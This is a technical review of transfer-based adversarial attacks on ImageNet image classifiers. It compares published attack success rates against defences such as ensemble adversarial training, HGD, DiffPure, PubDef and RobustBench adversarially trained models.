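Ensemble adversarial training gave little protection against white-box attacks in tests by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018). Their paper, *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested several defended ImageNet models against a set of white-box attacks with perturbations of up to 16/255 and at most ten steps. Accuracy under attack was 1.3% with ensemble adversarial training and 0.7% with ordinary training. Even these attacks may have been too weak, since Kannan and colleagues' own defence kept 27.9% accuracy in the same test, and *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial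 Logit Pairing* (2018) later reduced that to 0.6%.

Xie and colleagues found a similar collapse in IncRes-v2ens, using 5,000 images that it originally classified correctly. Its accuracy under single-step FGSM rose from 84.4% to 90.2% as the budget grew from 2/255 to 10/255, but was only 0.2% and 0.9% under two iterative attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Those two attacks search for the smallest perturbation that works instead of keeping to a fixed budget, so their figures don't correspond to 16/255 or any other limit, but they still show that high accuracy under FGSM is weak evidence of robustness.

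A larger budget should make an attack more successful. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list a success rate that falls as the budget grows as a sign that a model's gradients mislead the attacker while the model remains vulnerable. With single-step adversarial training, the fall could also occur because networks tend to recognise regularities in FGSM images. Neither explanation implies that the model is robust.

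FIA beat every earlier method on its two other defended targets, but these had even weaker defenses by design. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* tested an Inception-v3 trained the same way as Adv-Inc-v3. Its accuracy was 77.6% on clean images and 73.9% under a single-step attack at 16/255, but only 1.5% under an iterative version of the attack. Even at 4/255, the iterative attack reduced accuracy to 7.5%, compared with 5.5% for an undefended network.

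By 2021, Tramèr and colleagues had already written that their method was not robust to iterative white-box attacks. They aimed for resistance to transfer attacks, which they considered more attainable, and they achieved it by the standards of 2017. At a budget of about 16/255, the strongest of 20 transfer attacks raised IncRes-v2ens's error rate from 20.2% on clean images to 27.0%. For the two Inception-v3 models, the rate rose from about 24% to about 34%.

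Attacks had begun to overcome that resistance before variance tuning and FIA appeared. In 2018, Kannan and colleagues transferred an iterative attack from their own adversarially trained network and cut the accuracy of an ensemble-trained Inception-v3 from 66.6% to 47.1%. Anyone could also download the defended networks and use them as surrogates. One entry described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) computed its perturbations on eight networks at once, including all three from Tramèr and colleagues. The 2021 papers used only undefended surrogates, which makes their success rates more impressive as tests of transfer, but those rates do not measure the strongest attack available against these targets.

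### What happened to the filters and random transformations

The preprocessing defences had fared no better by 2021. A filter such as JPEG compression blocks an ordinary white-box attack because its rounding step has no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues got around this by running the picture through the real filter and computing the gradient as though the filter had left it unchanged. The approximation works because a good filter changes the picture only slightly.

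For random transformations, they averaged the gradient over many random versions of the picture at each step, so the perturbation had to work across the whole range of transformations instead of for just one. DIM does something similar in a transfer attack, but it draws only one random version per step.

With these two techniques, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet pictures to zero against both JPEG compression and bit reduction, using the smallest budget that the designers of that set of defences had considered. They also reduced accuracy to zero against random resizing and padding at 8/255, half the budget of the 2021 papers. Xie and colleagues, who proposed random resizing and padding, had only reduced accuracy to 32.8% with their strongest attack, and had called an attack over all the random patterns computationally impossible.

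Athalye and Carlini broke HGD, the winner of the 2017 competition, by running ordinary PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together. With a budget of only 4/255, the attack reduced accuracy to zero. Tramèr and colleagues reported that in the competition itself, HGD had averaged 95.3% accuracy over all the submitted attacks, but only 11.8% against the worst of them.

In these white-box tests, the JPEG, bit reduction and resizing defences were placed in front of an ordinary Inception-v3, whereas Wang and He put theirs in front of ensemble-trained networks. Combining these defences with ensemble training might make a model somewhat harder to attack, but there is little reason to expect a large difference, because ensemble adversarial training alone gave almost no white-box robustness.

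By the end of 2019, a much harder ImageNet target was publicly available: a ResNet-152 with feature denoising that had undergone PGD adversarial training for a budget of 16/255. Dong, Fu and colleagues found it the most robust of eight models under white-box attack, and described the randomised and filter-based defences among the eight as "already broken". The ResNet-152 matched the dataset and budget of the 2021 experiments, but neither paper tested it or any other PGD-trained classifier. Feature denoising is usually abbreviated FD, which Wang and He use for feature distillation, the JPEG-based filter.

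## How do the gains differ from one kind of defence to another?

At least six of the nine defences in Wang and He's main test contained the same two ensemble-trained networks, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds of defence. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues ran more than a hundred attacks under common settings against a wider range of defences: an adversarially trained network, HGD, randomised smoothing, NRP and DiffPure. Most of the attacks used an undefended ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The untargeted attacks took ten steps within a budget of 16/255, on 1,000 ImageNet images.

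The first column of numbers below gives the average over seven undefended networks, four of which are vision transformers. MEF is the later name for NCS, and OPS is a 2025 attack explained further on.

| Attack | Undefended (average) | Adversarial training | HGD | Randomised smoothing | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 34.3% | 40.6% | 17.9% | 27.4% | 58.5% | 13.3% |
| VMI-FGSM | 54.6% | 41.9% | 47.5% | 30.5% | 61.3% | 22.9% |
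| FIA | 39.4% | 41.1% | 19.2% | 28.0% | 58.4% | 12.1% |
| RPA | 65.3% | 45.0% | 58.3% | 33.2% | 70.8% | 23.6% |
| P2FA | 79.6% | 43.9% | 66.3% | 32.2% | 79.5% | 22.2% |
| BFA | 80.7% | 44.6% | 78.0% | 33.0% | 79.7% | 26.0% |
| PGN | 75.7% | 49.0% | 75.2% | 42.3% | 78.0% | 44.5% |
| MEF | 86.7% | 47.6% | 86.7% | 41.2% | 81.6% | 44.3% |
| OPS | 96.5% | 60.9% | 98.1% | 69.4% | 92.5% | 88.9% |

Variance tuning adds 20 points to MI-FGSM's average on undefended networks. It adds more against HGD (30 points) and about half as much against DiffPure. The gain is about three points against randomised smoothing and NRP, and 1.3 against the adversarially trained network.

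HGD provides little protection here. The stronger the attack, the closer its success rate against HGD comes to its average against undefended models, and for MEF the two figures are identical. The perturbations from recent attacks evidently pass through HGD's denoiser.

The ranking of the attacks also changes with the defence. BFA, a descendant of FIA, beats PGN by five points on undefended networks and by two or three against HGD and NRP. But PGN leads by four points against adversarial training, nine against randomised smoothing and 18 against DiffPure. This is probably because PGN averages gradients over neighbours up to three times the budget away, which favours perturbations that still work in heavy noise, such as the noise that randomised smoothing and DiffPure add to the picture. BFA's weights instead favour features that other networks share, which need not help against noise.

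### Subtracting the clean error

The adversarially trained target comes from *Fast is Better than Free*, a 2020 paper by Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter. Their method trains on single-step perturbations that start from a random point within the perturbation limit, which takes far less computation than PGD adversarial training. Wang and colleagues' success rates include this model's errors on clean images, but they do not report its clean error rate.

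The weakest attacks, which score between 38.4% and about 40% against this target, give a fair estimate of it. If $c$ is the clean error and $s$ the attack's score, the share of originally correct answers that the attack breaks is about

$$\frac{s-c}{1-c}$$

This assumes that attacks seldom turn a wrong answer into a right one. Randomised smoothing needs the same correction, since even I-FGSM scores 26.2% against it. Taking 38.4% and 26.2% as the two clean errors gives these estimates:

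| Attack | Correct answers broken, adversarial training | Correct answers broken, randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| VMI-FGSM | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| FIA | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| RPA | 10.7% | 9.5% |
| P2FA | 8.9% | 8.1% |
| BFA | 10.1% | 9.2% |
| PGN | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| MEF | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| OPS | 36.5% | 58.5% |

So a score of 41.9% for VMI-FGSM probably means that the attack turned about one in eighteen of the adversarially trained network's correct answers into wrong ones. If the network's clean error is really 39.6%, that share falls to 3.8%, or one in twenty-six. The gain from variance tuning is 1.3 points, or 13 out of 1,000 images. It depends much less on the assumed clean error, which cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

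The benchmark's targeted attacks can be compared without estimating clean error, which hardly inflates their scores because an ordinary mistake seldom lands on the attacker's chosen label. L2T, which learns which image transformations to apply at each step, reached the chosen label on 80.5% of pictures against the undefended VGG-16 and on 86.8% against HGD. It succeeded on 0.2% against the adversarially trained network, on none against randomised smoothing, and on fewer than 3% against NRP and DiffPure. These figures understate the damage an untargeted attack can do, but they clearly separate HGD from the other four defences.

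Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, measured the clean errors directly. Their study, which they revised in September 2025, compares 23 transfer attacks and a PGD baseline on 5,000 pictures that four undefended networks all classify correctly. The surrogate is again ResNet-50 and the budget 16/255. Their version of variance tuning averages the gradient over noisy copies and leaves out momentum, so its natural baseline is PGD. (They gave it five copies a step, the same number as the other attacks of its kind.)

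| Attack | HGD | NRP | DiffPure | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with feature denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean error) | 2.0% | 9.8% | 8.3% | 22.2% | 18.6% |
| PGD | 84.5% | 78.9% | 13.1% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 87.5% | 49.4% | 21.4% | 22.6% | 18.9% |
| Variance tuning | 97.8% | 80.5% | 19.1% | 22.8% | 19.1% |
| FIA | 98.1% | 71.6% | 28.5% | 25.1% | 21.3% |

PGD has no measurable effect on the two adversarially trained networks. Variance tuning turns fewer than 1% of the correct answers into errors, and FIA between 3% and 4%. One of the other attacks scores slightly below the clean error on both networks, so attacks sometimes correct a mistake. The true clean error in the 2026 benchmark could therefore also be slightly above the benchmark's lowest score.

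Zhao and colleagues list the training budget for both networks as 8/255, whereas Dong, Fu and colleagues give 16/255 for a feature-denoising network. If 8/255 is right, the networks withstood perturbations twice as large as those they were trained on.

A third adversarially trained network did far worse. Its clean error was 23.0%, but PGD raised the error to 61.2%, variance tuning to 63.3% and FIA to 68.2%. It did worse because its training limited the overall length of the perturbation to 3.0, instead of limiting the change to each pixel value separately. A perturbation that changes every value of a 224 by 224 picture by 16/255 has a length of about 24, eight times that limit. How well an adversarially trained network resists these attacks therefore depends heavily on the type and size of perturbation used in its training.

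### Why does FIA do so badly in the benchmark?

In the paper that introduced it, FIA beat MI-FGSM by 16 to 37 points on every defended target. In the 2026 benchmark, it was within 1.3 points of MI-FGSM on all five defences and slightly behind on two.

The defences cannot be the main reason for FIA's weak results, because FIA also does poorly on the undefended networks, where it leads MI-FGSM by only five points. The mask setting is also an unlikely cause. FIA has one setting for defended targets and another for undefended ones, so whichever the benchmark used should have given good results on one of the two groups.

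ResNet-50 cannot be a bad surrogate in general either. Zhao and colleagues also ran FIA from a ResNet-50, with 30 masks and a deletion probability of 0.3. It fooled the undefended Inception-v3 on 88.4% of images, compared with 55.8% for MI-FGSM. The corresponding figures in the benchmark are 40.2% for FIA and 37.4% for MI-FGSM.

Three differences between the two studies remain:

- **The layer.** Zhao and colleagues attacked a middle layer, which always worked best in their tests, while the last layer did much worse. The benchmark paper does not name the layer. FIA fools the benchmark's surrogate on 98.0% of pictures yet transfers poorly, which is the pattern that Zhang, Wu and colleagues saw when they attacked a layer too deep in the network.
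- **The number of steps.** Zhao and colleagues ran FIA for 50 steps because feature attacks were slow to converge in their tests, and the benchmark allowed ten. But Wang, Guo and colleagues also used ten steps in the original paper, with much better results.
- **The surrogate's weights.** The standard public ResNet-50 now comes with newer weights, from training with stronger data augmentation, and Wang and colleagues recommend using these. If they did so themselves, their surrogate was a different network from the one in older studies, with different features in its middle layers. All the basic attacks do transfer less well in their benchmark than in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

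RPA differs from FIA only in its masks. In its original paper, RPA showed only a small gain over the best earlier attacks on undefended networks, but in the benchmark it beats FIA by 26 points on those networks. The change of masks is unlikely to explain so large a gap unless something went wrong with the benchmark's version of FIA, which uses pixel masks. The benchmark therefore probably understates what FIA can do with a well-chosen layer.

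The dispute hardly matters for adversarial training. Even in Zhao and colleagues' study, where FIA works very well on undefended networks, it raises the error of adversarially trained networks by less than three points.

### OPS, and what it costs

PGN and MEF were the strongest gradient-based attacks in the benchmark. Each caused the adversarially trained network and the smoothed classifier to misclassify an estimated 15% to 22% of the images they had classified correctly. OPS did far better, and among the untargeted attacks, only DRA, which retrains the surrogate, scored higher than OPS against adversarial training.

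Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, designed OPS (operator-perturbation-based stochastic optimisation) as a way to imitate many surrogates with one. It joins the two ideas that earlier attacks kept apart, noisy neighbours and image transformations. At each step, the attacker:

1. computes the gradient at the current picture;
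2. draws $N_e$ random perturbations $r$, with radii from half the budget to three times the budget;
3. draws $N_p$ random transformations for each perturbation, and computes the gradient of the loss at the transformed noisy picture;
4. averages all the gradients and passes the result to the momentum loop of MI-FGSM.

OPS's transformations include common data augmentations and those used in SIM and DIM, and it chains up to four of them. With no transformations and one fixed radius, the attack would reduce to momentum with plain neighbourhood averaging, which is close to variance tuning. Its novelty is making the perturbation work under noise and a random chain of distortions at the same time.

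Guo and colleagues justify OPS by defining the distance between any two classifiers as the difference between their average losses. The surrogate and the target both have a low average loss, so they must be close, and sampling classifiers near the surrogate should help the attacker reach the target. This definition makes the argument weak, because two networks with equal average losses have a distance of zero even if they rely on completely different features. Closeness therefore does not imply that the same perturbation fools both, and the evidence for OPS is its results.

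A run with $T$ steps requires $T(N_p N_e + 1)$ gradients. The default of ten steps, with five perturbations and five transformations, requires 260 gradients, compared with 210 for VMI-FGSM. The largest version in the paper draws 30 of each and needs 9,010. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, Guo and colleagues tested these versions on defended networks, including two from *Fast is Better than Free* that differ only in the perturbation budget used for training.

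| Attack from ResNet-18 | Gradients per picture | Three ensemble-trained networks | Trained at 2/255 | Trained at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMI-FGSM | 210 | 45.0–57.1% | 31.0% | 35.6% |
| PGN | 400 | 54.1–68.5% | 41.7% | 41.2% |
| OPS, default | 260 | 85.0–91.4% | 51.1% | 47.1% |
| OPS, largest | 9,010 | 95.5–97.8% | 61.2% | 52.2% |

With nearly the same amount of computation as VMI-FGSM, the default version gains 33 to 40 points on the ensemble-trained networks, 20 points on the network trained at 2/255, and 11.5 on the one trained at 4/255. Using 35 times as much computation adds only ten more points at 2/255 and five at 4/255. Protection increases with the perturbation size used in training, as one would expect if these two networks are robust and the ensemble-trained ones are not.

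The table also shows that VMI-FGSM unexpectedly scores higher against the more heavily trained of the two networks. This is probably because training at a larger budget lowers accuracy on clean images, and a weak attack's score consists mostly of mistakes the network would make without it. The order reverses only when the attack is strong enough.

More samples helped OPS until $N_p$ and $N_e$ reached about 20, or about 4,000 gradients. Guo and colleagues also found that with few samples, OPS did worse than two simpler attacks, DIM and its later version, DEM, for the same running time. Their explanation is that resizing and padding work better than most of the other transformations, and a small random draw often misses them.

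The benchmark paper leaves the number of samples to its published code, so readers can't tell from the text alone how much computation the 60.9% against adversarial training and the 88.9% against DiffPure took. Its targeted results for OPS also look wrong. They show OPS reaching the chosen label on 45.2% of pictures against the adversarially trained network but only 19.7% against the undefended VGG-16, while every other targeted attack in the benchmark scores 0.3% or less against the adversarially trained network. Perhaps the defence figures for OPS count any wrong label as a success. The untargeted figures show no such reversal and agree in direction with Guo and colleagues' own tests.

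### What the purifiers remove

DiffPure's designers reported that it was more robust to white-box attacks than adversarial training, so Zhao and colleagues were surprised to find it vulnerable to some transfer attacks. CDA, which trains a generator network to produce the perturbation in one pass, raised DiffPure's error from 8.3% to 62.0%, and an attack that used an adversarially trained surrogate raised it to 69.4%. These were the two largest increases. Variance tuning and FIA raised the error much less.

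The proposed explanation is that DiffPure removes fine patterns in the perturbation, which resemble the noise it adds, but leaves broad ones in place.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 64 steps out of 255. A perturbation that moves neighbouring pixels up and down by 16 steps is a quarter the size of the noise and is hidden by it. If the perturbation instead raises a whole patch of 16 by 16 pixels by 16 steps, the noise in the 256 pixels largely averages out, leaving an uncertainty of only 4 steps in the patch's average brightness. The raised patch then stands out clearly, and the diffusion model is likely to treat it as part of the picture.

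The 2026 benchmark contains independent support for this account. TIM blurs the gradient, which should favour broad patterns. Adding it to MI-FGSM lowers the average success rate on the seven undefended networks from 34.3% to 31.1% but raises success against DiffPure from 13.3% to 32.3%, so a general improvement in transfer cannot explain the gain. Zhao and colleagues' version of TIM, which shifts the image instead of blurring the gradient, scored only 16.1% against DiffPure, hardly better than PGD's 13.1%.

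Zhao and colleagues describe NRP as having the opposite weakness. Its designers trained it on perturbations that distort a network's features. These perturbations tend to be broad, so NRP removes broad patterns and lets fine ones through. CDA scored 3.9% against NRP, which is lower than the 9.8% error rate of NRP's classifier on clean images. Many of the attacks that produce finer patterns scored around 80%.

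The evidence for this half of the explanation is less consistent. MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM produce very similar perturbations, but they scored 49.4% and 83.3% against NRP. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues also includes CDA, under the name CDTP, but the pattern is reversed there, with scores of 70.8% against NRP and 32.5% against DiffPure. The two teams may have used differently trained generators, but when NRP's failure rate against one attack ranges from 4% to 71%, it is hard to predict from the attack's name how well the defence will work. Zhao and colleagues concluded that an attack's success depends heavily on the defence it meets, and they recommend that designers test their defences against several categories of attack.

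Most attacks also scored above 95% against all three simple filters tested, which included bit reduction and random resizing. These figures may not measure transfer to another network. PGD succeeded on 98% to 100% of images when the filters were used but on only 79.6% against an undefended DenseNet-121, which would make sense if the classifier behind the filters was the surrogate itself.

Zhao and colleagues repeated some of their tests at a perturbation budget of 8/255, but only on undefended networks, so they did not test whether DiffPure remains weak against broad patterns at that budget.

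### PubDef, a defence trained against transfer attacks

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2024) argued in *PUBDEF* that adversarial training sacrifices clean accuracy to stop attackers who know a network's weights, and that many real attackers don't know them. A company can keep its weights secret and watch for suspicious series of queries, but it cannot stop someone from computing perturbations on a downloaded public model. Sitawarin and colleagues designed PubDef to resist this kind of attacker, who they assume can access every public model for the task but cannot train a new one.

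PubDef's training adds perturbations from a fixed set of attacks, each a pairing of a public surrogate with an attack algorithm. If $x_i^{adv}$ is the picture produced by attack $i$ and $\pi_i$ the probability of that attack, the trainer solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[J(x,y;\theta) + \sum_i \pi_i\, J(x_i^{adv},y;\theta)\Big]$$

Unlike in PGD adversarial training, the perturbations don't depend on $\theta$, so the network has an easier task. In practice, the trainer picks one attack at random for each training step.

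PubDef resembles ensemble adversarial training. The main differences are that PubDef trains on PGD perturbations instead of single-step ones and uses surrogates chosen for their variety. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the surrogates' training method mattered most. For ImageNet, their surrogates were an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and one trained to cope with image corruptions such as blur.

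A single network can learn to resist several surrogates at once. In a small trial, Sitawarin and colleagues trained four networks, each against a different surrogate. A defender who chose among these networks at random, in the best possible proportions, could expect only 73% accuracy against a well-prepared attacker. One network trained on an even mixture of the four attacks kept between 90.4% and 96.3% accuracy against each attack.

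The main ImageNet test of PubDef used 11 attack algorithms on 24 public surrogates, half of them robustly trained, and measured accuracy under the most damaging of the 264 combinations. PubDef kept about 62% to 63% accuracy under attack, with 78.6% on clean pictures. The best adversarially trained network of the same design kept 36.2%, with 63.0% on clean pictures. An undefended network fell to 0% under attack, and its clean accuracy of 80.4% was less than two points above PubDef's.

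Those results are for a budget of 4/255. Zhao and colleagues attacked PubDef at 16/255 and got very different results, which the table shows alongside those for two undefended networks.

| Attack from ResNet-50 | PubDef | Undefended Inception-v3 | Undefended DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean error) | 4.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD | 48.7% | 43.6% | 79.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 60.8% | 55.8% | 85.7% |
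| Variance tuning | 79.1% | 67.1% | 95.4% |
| FIA | 92.6% | 88.4% | 97.5% |

When the attacker's perturbation budget is four times the one used in its training, PubDef is easier to fool than an undefended Inception-v3. This comparison is slightly unfair to PubDef, because it shares the surrogate's ResNet-50 architecture, while Inception-v3 is unusually hard to fool with attacks from other networks. Compared with DenseNet-121, PubDef still appears to offer some protection, though not much once the attacker uses FIA.

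Both 2021 techniques make large gains against PubDef. Variance tuning adds 30 points to PGD, and FIA adds 44. The same perturbations raised the error of the adversarially trained networks in that study by no more than three points. PubDef learned to resist perturbations of the kind and size used in its training, much as the ensemble-trained networks did, and a better attack produces a larger perturbation than those it trained on.

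Zhao and colleagues also tried the attacks on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service whose design and training data the attacker does not know. The service uses its own labels, so they counted a success whenever the top label changed. PGD changed it on 55 of 100 pictures, variance tuning on 61 and FIA on 74. With so few pictures, variance tuning's six extra successes over PGD could be chance, but FIA's 19 probably are not.

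## What remains at a small budget against leading adversarially trained models?

PubDef did badly at 16/255, four times the budget its designers intended, and most of the results so far come from that larger budget. Djilani and colleagues instead used a budget of 4/255 to attack nine adversarially trained models from RobustBench, including several near the top of the leaderboard. They generated the adversarial examples on an undefended WideResNet-50-2, a wider version of ResNet-50, using MI-FGSM and both forms of variance tuning.

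The test used the same 5,000 ImageNet images as RobustBench. The success rates count only changed predictions, so they start near zero. The team most likely divided by the number of images the target originally classified correctly, since MI-FGSM's 0.37% on one target would otherwise be 18.5 of the 5,000 images. If so, the rates measure the share of correct predictions that an attack makes wrong, which previously had to be estimated for the 2026 benchmark.

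### Results at 4/255

Hadi Salman and colleagues trained the first three defended networks in the table in 2020, using standard adversarial training. Chang Liu and colleagues trained the two ConvNeXt and two Swin models, which are much larger, and added heavy data augmentation, extensive pretraining and weight averaging. ViT-S with a convolutional stem is a small vision transformer with ordinary convolutional layers at its input. The last row is for a mixture of an adversarially trained model and an ordinary one. The AutoAttack column shows how often an attacker with access to the target itself succeeds.

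| Target | AutoAttack | MI-FGSM | VMI-FGSM | VNI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | – | 57.77% | 66.79% | 68.00% |
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 1.28% | 1.24% | 1.35% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 1.68% | 1.89% | 1.72% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87% | 1.34% | 1.48% | 1.59% |
| ViT-S with convolutional stem | 34.76% | 0.89% | 0.97% | 1.00% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01% | 0.63% | 0.74% | 0.74% |
| Swin-B | 27.14% | 0.37% | 0.41% | 0.45% |
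| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 0.49% | 0.58% | 0.49% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 0.56% | 0.55% | 0.64% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L mixture | 25.48% | 2.03% | 2.40% | 2.48% |

Variance tuning still works at this budget when the target has no defence. It adds nine points to MI-FGSM on the undefended ResNet-50, and the Nesterov version adds ten. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50 it adds only 0.21 points, or six or seven images. On Swin-L, which has the highest robust accuracy of the nine models, VMI-FGSM does very slightly worse than MI-FGSM.

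These differences are too small to rank the attacks. A second set of results in the same paper, also for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at 4/255, gives 1.53% for MI-FGSM, 1.66% for VMI-FGSM and 1.85% for VNI-FGSM. The two variance-tuned attacks are in the opposite order here, and the two sets of figures differ by about as much as variance tuning adds. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. In both sets, each attack causes errors on fewer than 2% of the images that the model otherwise classifies correctly.

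Other transfer attacks do little better. LGV, which briefly retrains the surrogate and attacks a collection of the resulting networks, fooled the undefended ResNet-50 on 90% of images but the adversarially trained one on only 2.92%. That was still the highest rate in that comparison for an attack that did not query the target.

The settings may have made variance tuning somewhat less effective. Djilani and colleagues sampled five neighbours per step, compared with Wang and He's 20, and kept the neighbourhood at 1.5 times the budget. At a budget of 4/255, the noise therefore changes each pixel value by at most 6/255, compared with 24/255 at a budget of 16/255. Earlier experiments found that a wider neighbourhood helps against defended networks, and the budget limits only the submitted image, so an attacker can measure gradients much further out. Nobody seems to have tried a wider neighbourhood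 on the RobustBench models. The step size of 2/255 was also large for such a small budget, since a pixel value can reach its limit in two of the ten steps, after which it can only stay there or move back.

Still, these settings produced a clear gain on the undefended network, so they cannot explain why almost none of it remains on the defended ones. As with LeNet, a better explanation is that adversarial training apparently gives the target's loss a different broad slope from the surrogate's. Djilani and colleagues similarly attribute the failure of MI-FGSM and variance tuning to a smoother loss, whose gradients no longer point in the same direction as an ordinary network's.

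Their results for TIM fit this account. Their TIM is DIM with a blurred gradient, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the blur. On the undefended ResNet-50, blurring lowers success from 71.31% to 43.59%. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50 it raises success from 2.20% to 2.81%, and on Swin-L from 0.85% to 1.14%, about twice the rate of VMI-FGSM. The 2026 benchmark showed the same pattern with DiffPure. Against adversarially trained models, broad perturbation patterns seem to help more than a well-averaged gradient, although neither succeeds often at this budget.

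### Larger budgets and more steps

At a budget of 4/255, VMI-FGSM has a success rate of 66.79% on the undefended ResNet-50 and 1.66% on the adversarially trained one. Djilani and colleagues also report rates of 94.79% and 12.74% on these models in a table about the number of steps, but their appendix confirms that they had raised the budget to 16/255 for those tests. A reader who skims the paper could mistake the higher rates for small-budget results.

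The next table shows how success grows with the budget. Each cell gives MI-FGSM first and VMI-FGSM second.

| Target | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 57.77%, 66.79% | 77.33%, 87.59% | 88.79%, 94.79% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 1.68%, 1.89% | 3.56%, 4.37% | 11.24%, 13.71% |
| Swin-L | 0.56%, 0.55% | 1.25%, 1.51% | 3.43%, 5.07% |
| Mixture | 2.03%, 2.40% | 3.46%, 4.38% | 6.23%, 9.37% |

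Variance tuning's advantage over MI-FGSM returns as the budget grows. Across the nine defended models, it lies between −0.04 and 0.37 points at 4/255, between 0.26 and 0.92 at 8/255, and between 1.3 and 3.1 at 16/255. On Swin-L at 16/255, VMI-FGSM causes nearly 50% more misclassifications than MI-FGSM. Variance tuning therefore improves transfer to adversarially trained models by only one to three points, and only at budgets well above the one RobustBench uses to rank them.

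The models also lose accuracy gradually as the budget grows. Under VMI-FGSM at 16/255, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 still correctly classifies about 86% of the images it got right without an attack. PubDef, which has the same architecture, misclassified 79% of images when Zhao and colleagues attacked it with variance tuning at that budget. The surrogates differed, but a gap this wide suggests that PGD adversarial training gives some protection beyond its training budget and that training on a fixed set of transfer attacks gives very little.

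Adding steps changes attack success rates less than increasing the budget does. At 16/255, going from ten steps to fifty raised VMI-FGSM's success rate from 94.79% to 99.06% on the undefended ResNet-50 and from 12.74% to 14.82% on the adversarially trained one. On Swin-L, VMI-FGSM fell from 5.07% to 4.64% while MI-FGSM rose from 3.43% to 3.61%, so the advantage from variance tuning shrank by more than a third.

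The decline on Swin-L agrees with *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 30 transfer attacks and 29 that query the target. Averaging over all their targets, they found that MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and the variance-tuned versions of both do best at ten steps and get worse after that, while most other attacks level off at about fifty. They attribute the decline to momentum, which adds up past gradients without discounting older ones and eventually carries the image past the best direction. Smaller steps corrected this for MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM.

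Extra steps probably helped on ResNet-50 because it is closely related to WideResNet-50-2. An attack that overfits the surrogate loses little effectiveness on a target that shares many of the surrogate's peculiarities, but loses more on a transformer such as Swin-L.

### A defence with an ordinary model inside

Under AutoAttack, the mixture of ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L is the hardest of the nine models to break. It combines the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one with a nonlinear rule, to recover some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. At a budget of 4/255, however, it is the most vulnerable of the nine to transfer attacks using MI-FGSM and both forms of variance tuning. VMI-FGSM succeeds on 2.40% of images, over four times its rate on Swin-L. BASES, which uses ten undefended surrogates at once, succeeds on 4.77%, compared with 1.26% on Swin-L.

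Djilani and colleagues suspect that the mixture's ordinary component makes it vulnerable. Transfer attackers usually work on ordinary surrogates, so their perturbations suit that component, and when it is confidently wrong it can make the combined prediction wrong too. The effect of blurring the gradient supports this explanation. Blurring helps the attack on each of the eight other defended models but lowers its success on the mixture from 2.65% to 1.76%, just as it lowers success on an undefended network.

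The mixture's weakness is real but small, and it depends on the budget. In the paper's figures, the mixture is about as robust as the three adversarially trained ResNets at 8/255 and clearly more robust at 16/255, where VMI-FGSM succeeds on 9.37% of pictures against the mixture and on 12.5% to 13.7% against the ResNets. The paper nevertheless states that the pattern among the defences stays the same at larger budgets. The mixture remains weaker than Swin-L alone at every budget. This case shows that a model's rank under AutoAttack need not match its rank under transfer, because AutoAttack has to defeat both halves of the mixture together and gets no special benefit from a surrogate that resembles one of them.

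### Attacks that query the target

At a budget of 4/255, AutoAttack succeeds on 43.84% of images against the adversarially trained ResNet-50, so at least that many have a perturbation that works. VMI-FGSM finds one for 1.89%, or about one in 23 of the images known to be vulnerable. On Swin-L, it finds one for about one in 47. The models therefore resist these attacks mostly because the surrogate's gradients lead to perturbations that don't work on them.

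With a little feedback from the target, the Square attack succeeds far more often than VMI-FGSM, even though it uses no surrogate or gradients. It repeatedly picks a random square region, shifts the pixel values inside it to the limit of the budget, and sends the result to the target. It keeps the change if the target's scores move towards a mistake. With at most 1,000 queries per picture, Square succeeded on 16.05% of pictures against the adversarially trained ResNet-50 (more than eight times VMI-FGSM's rate) and 8.65% against Swin-L (roughly sixteen times).

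The comparison is uneven because a transfer attacker sends no queries, but it still matters to a defender. A service that lets strangers submit thousands of images and returns detailed scores is exposed to an attack far more effective than any computed on an ordinary surrogate. Returning only labels would help a good deal. SignFlip, which also gets 1,000 queries but sees only the label, reached 4.29% on ResNet-50 and 1.65% on Swin-L.

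(The paper also gives a figure of 79% for Square and describes it inconsistently. A summary box presents it as the success rate on the undefended network, while the main text ties it to a budget of 16/255 with twice as many queries.)

Two further attacks combine surrogates with queries, and both did poorly on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 at 4/255. BASES adjusts the weights of its ten surrogates according to the target's responses. Its success rate fell from 81.08% on the undefended network to 2.83%. TREMBA trains a generator network on four surrogates, then uses queries to search the patterns the generator can produce. Its success rate fell from 89.56% to 3.56%, and four times the computation raised it only to 5.24%. At the larger budget of 16/255, TREMBA reached 32.67% on ResNet-50 and 16.41% on Swin-L, well over twice the rate of VMI-FGSM on each.

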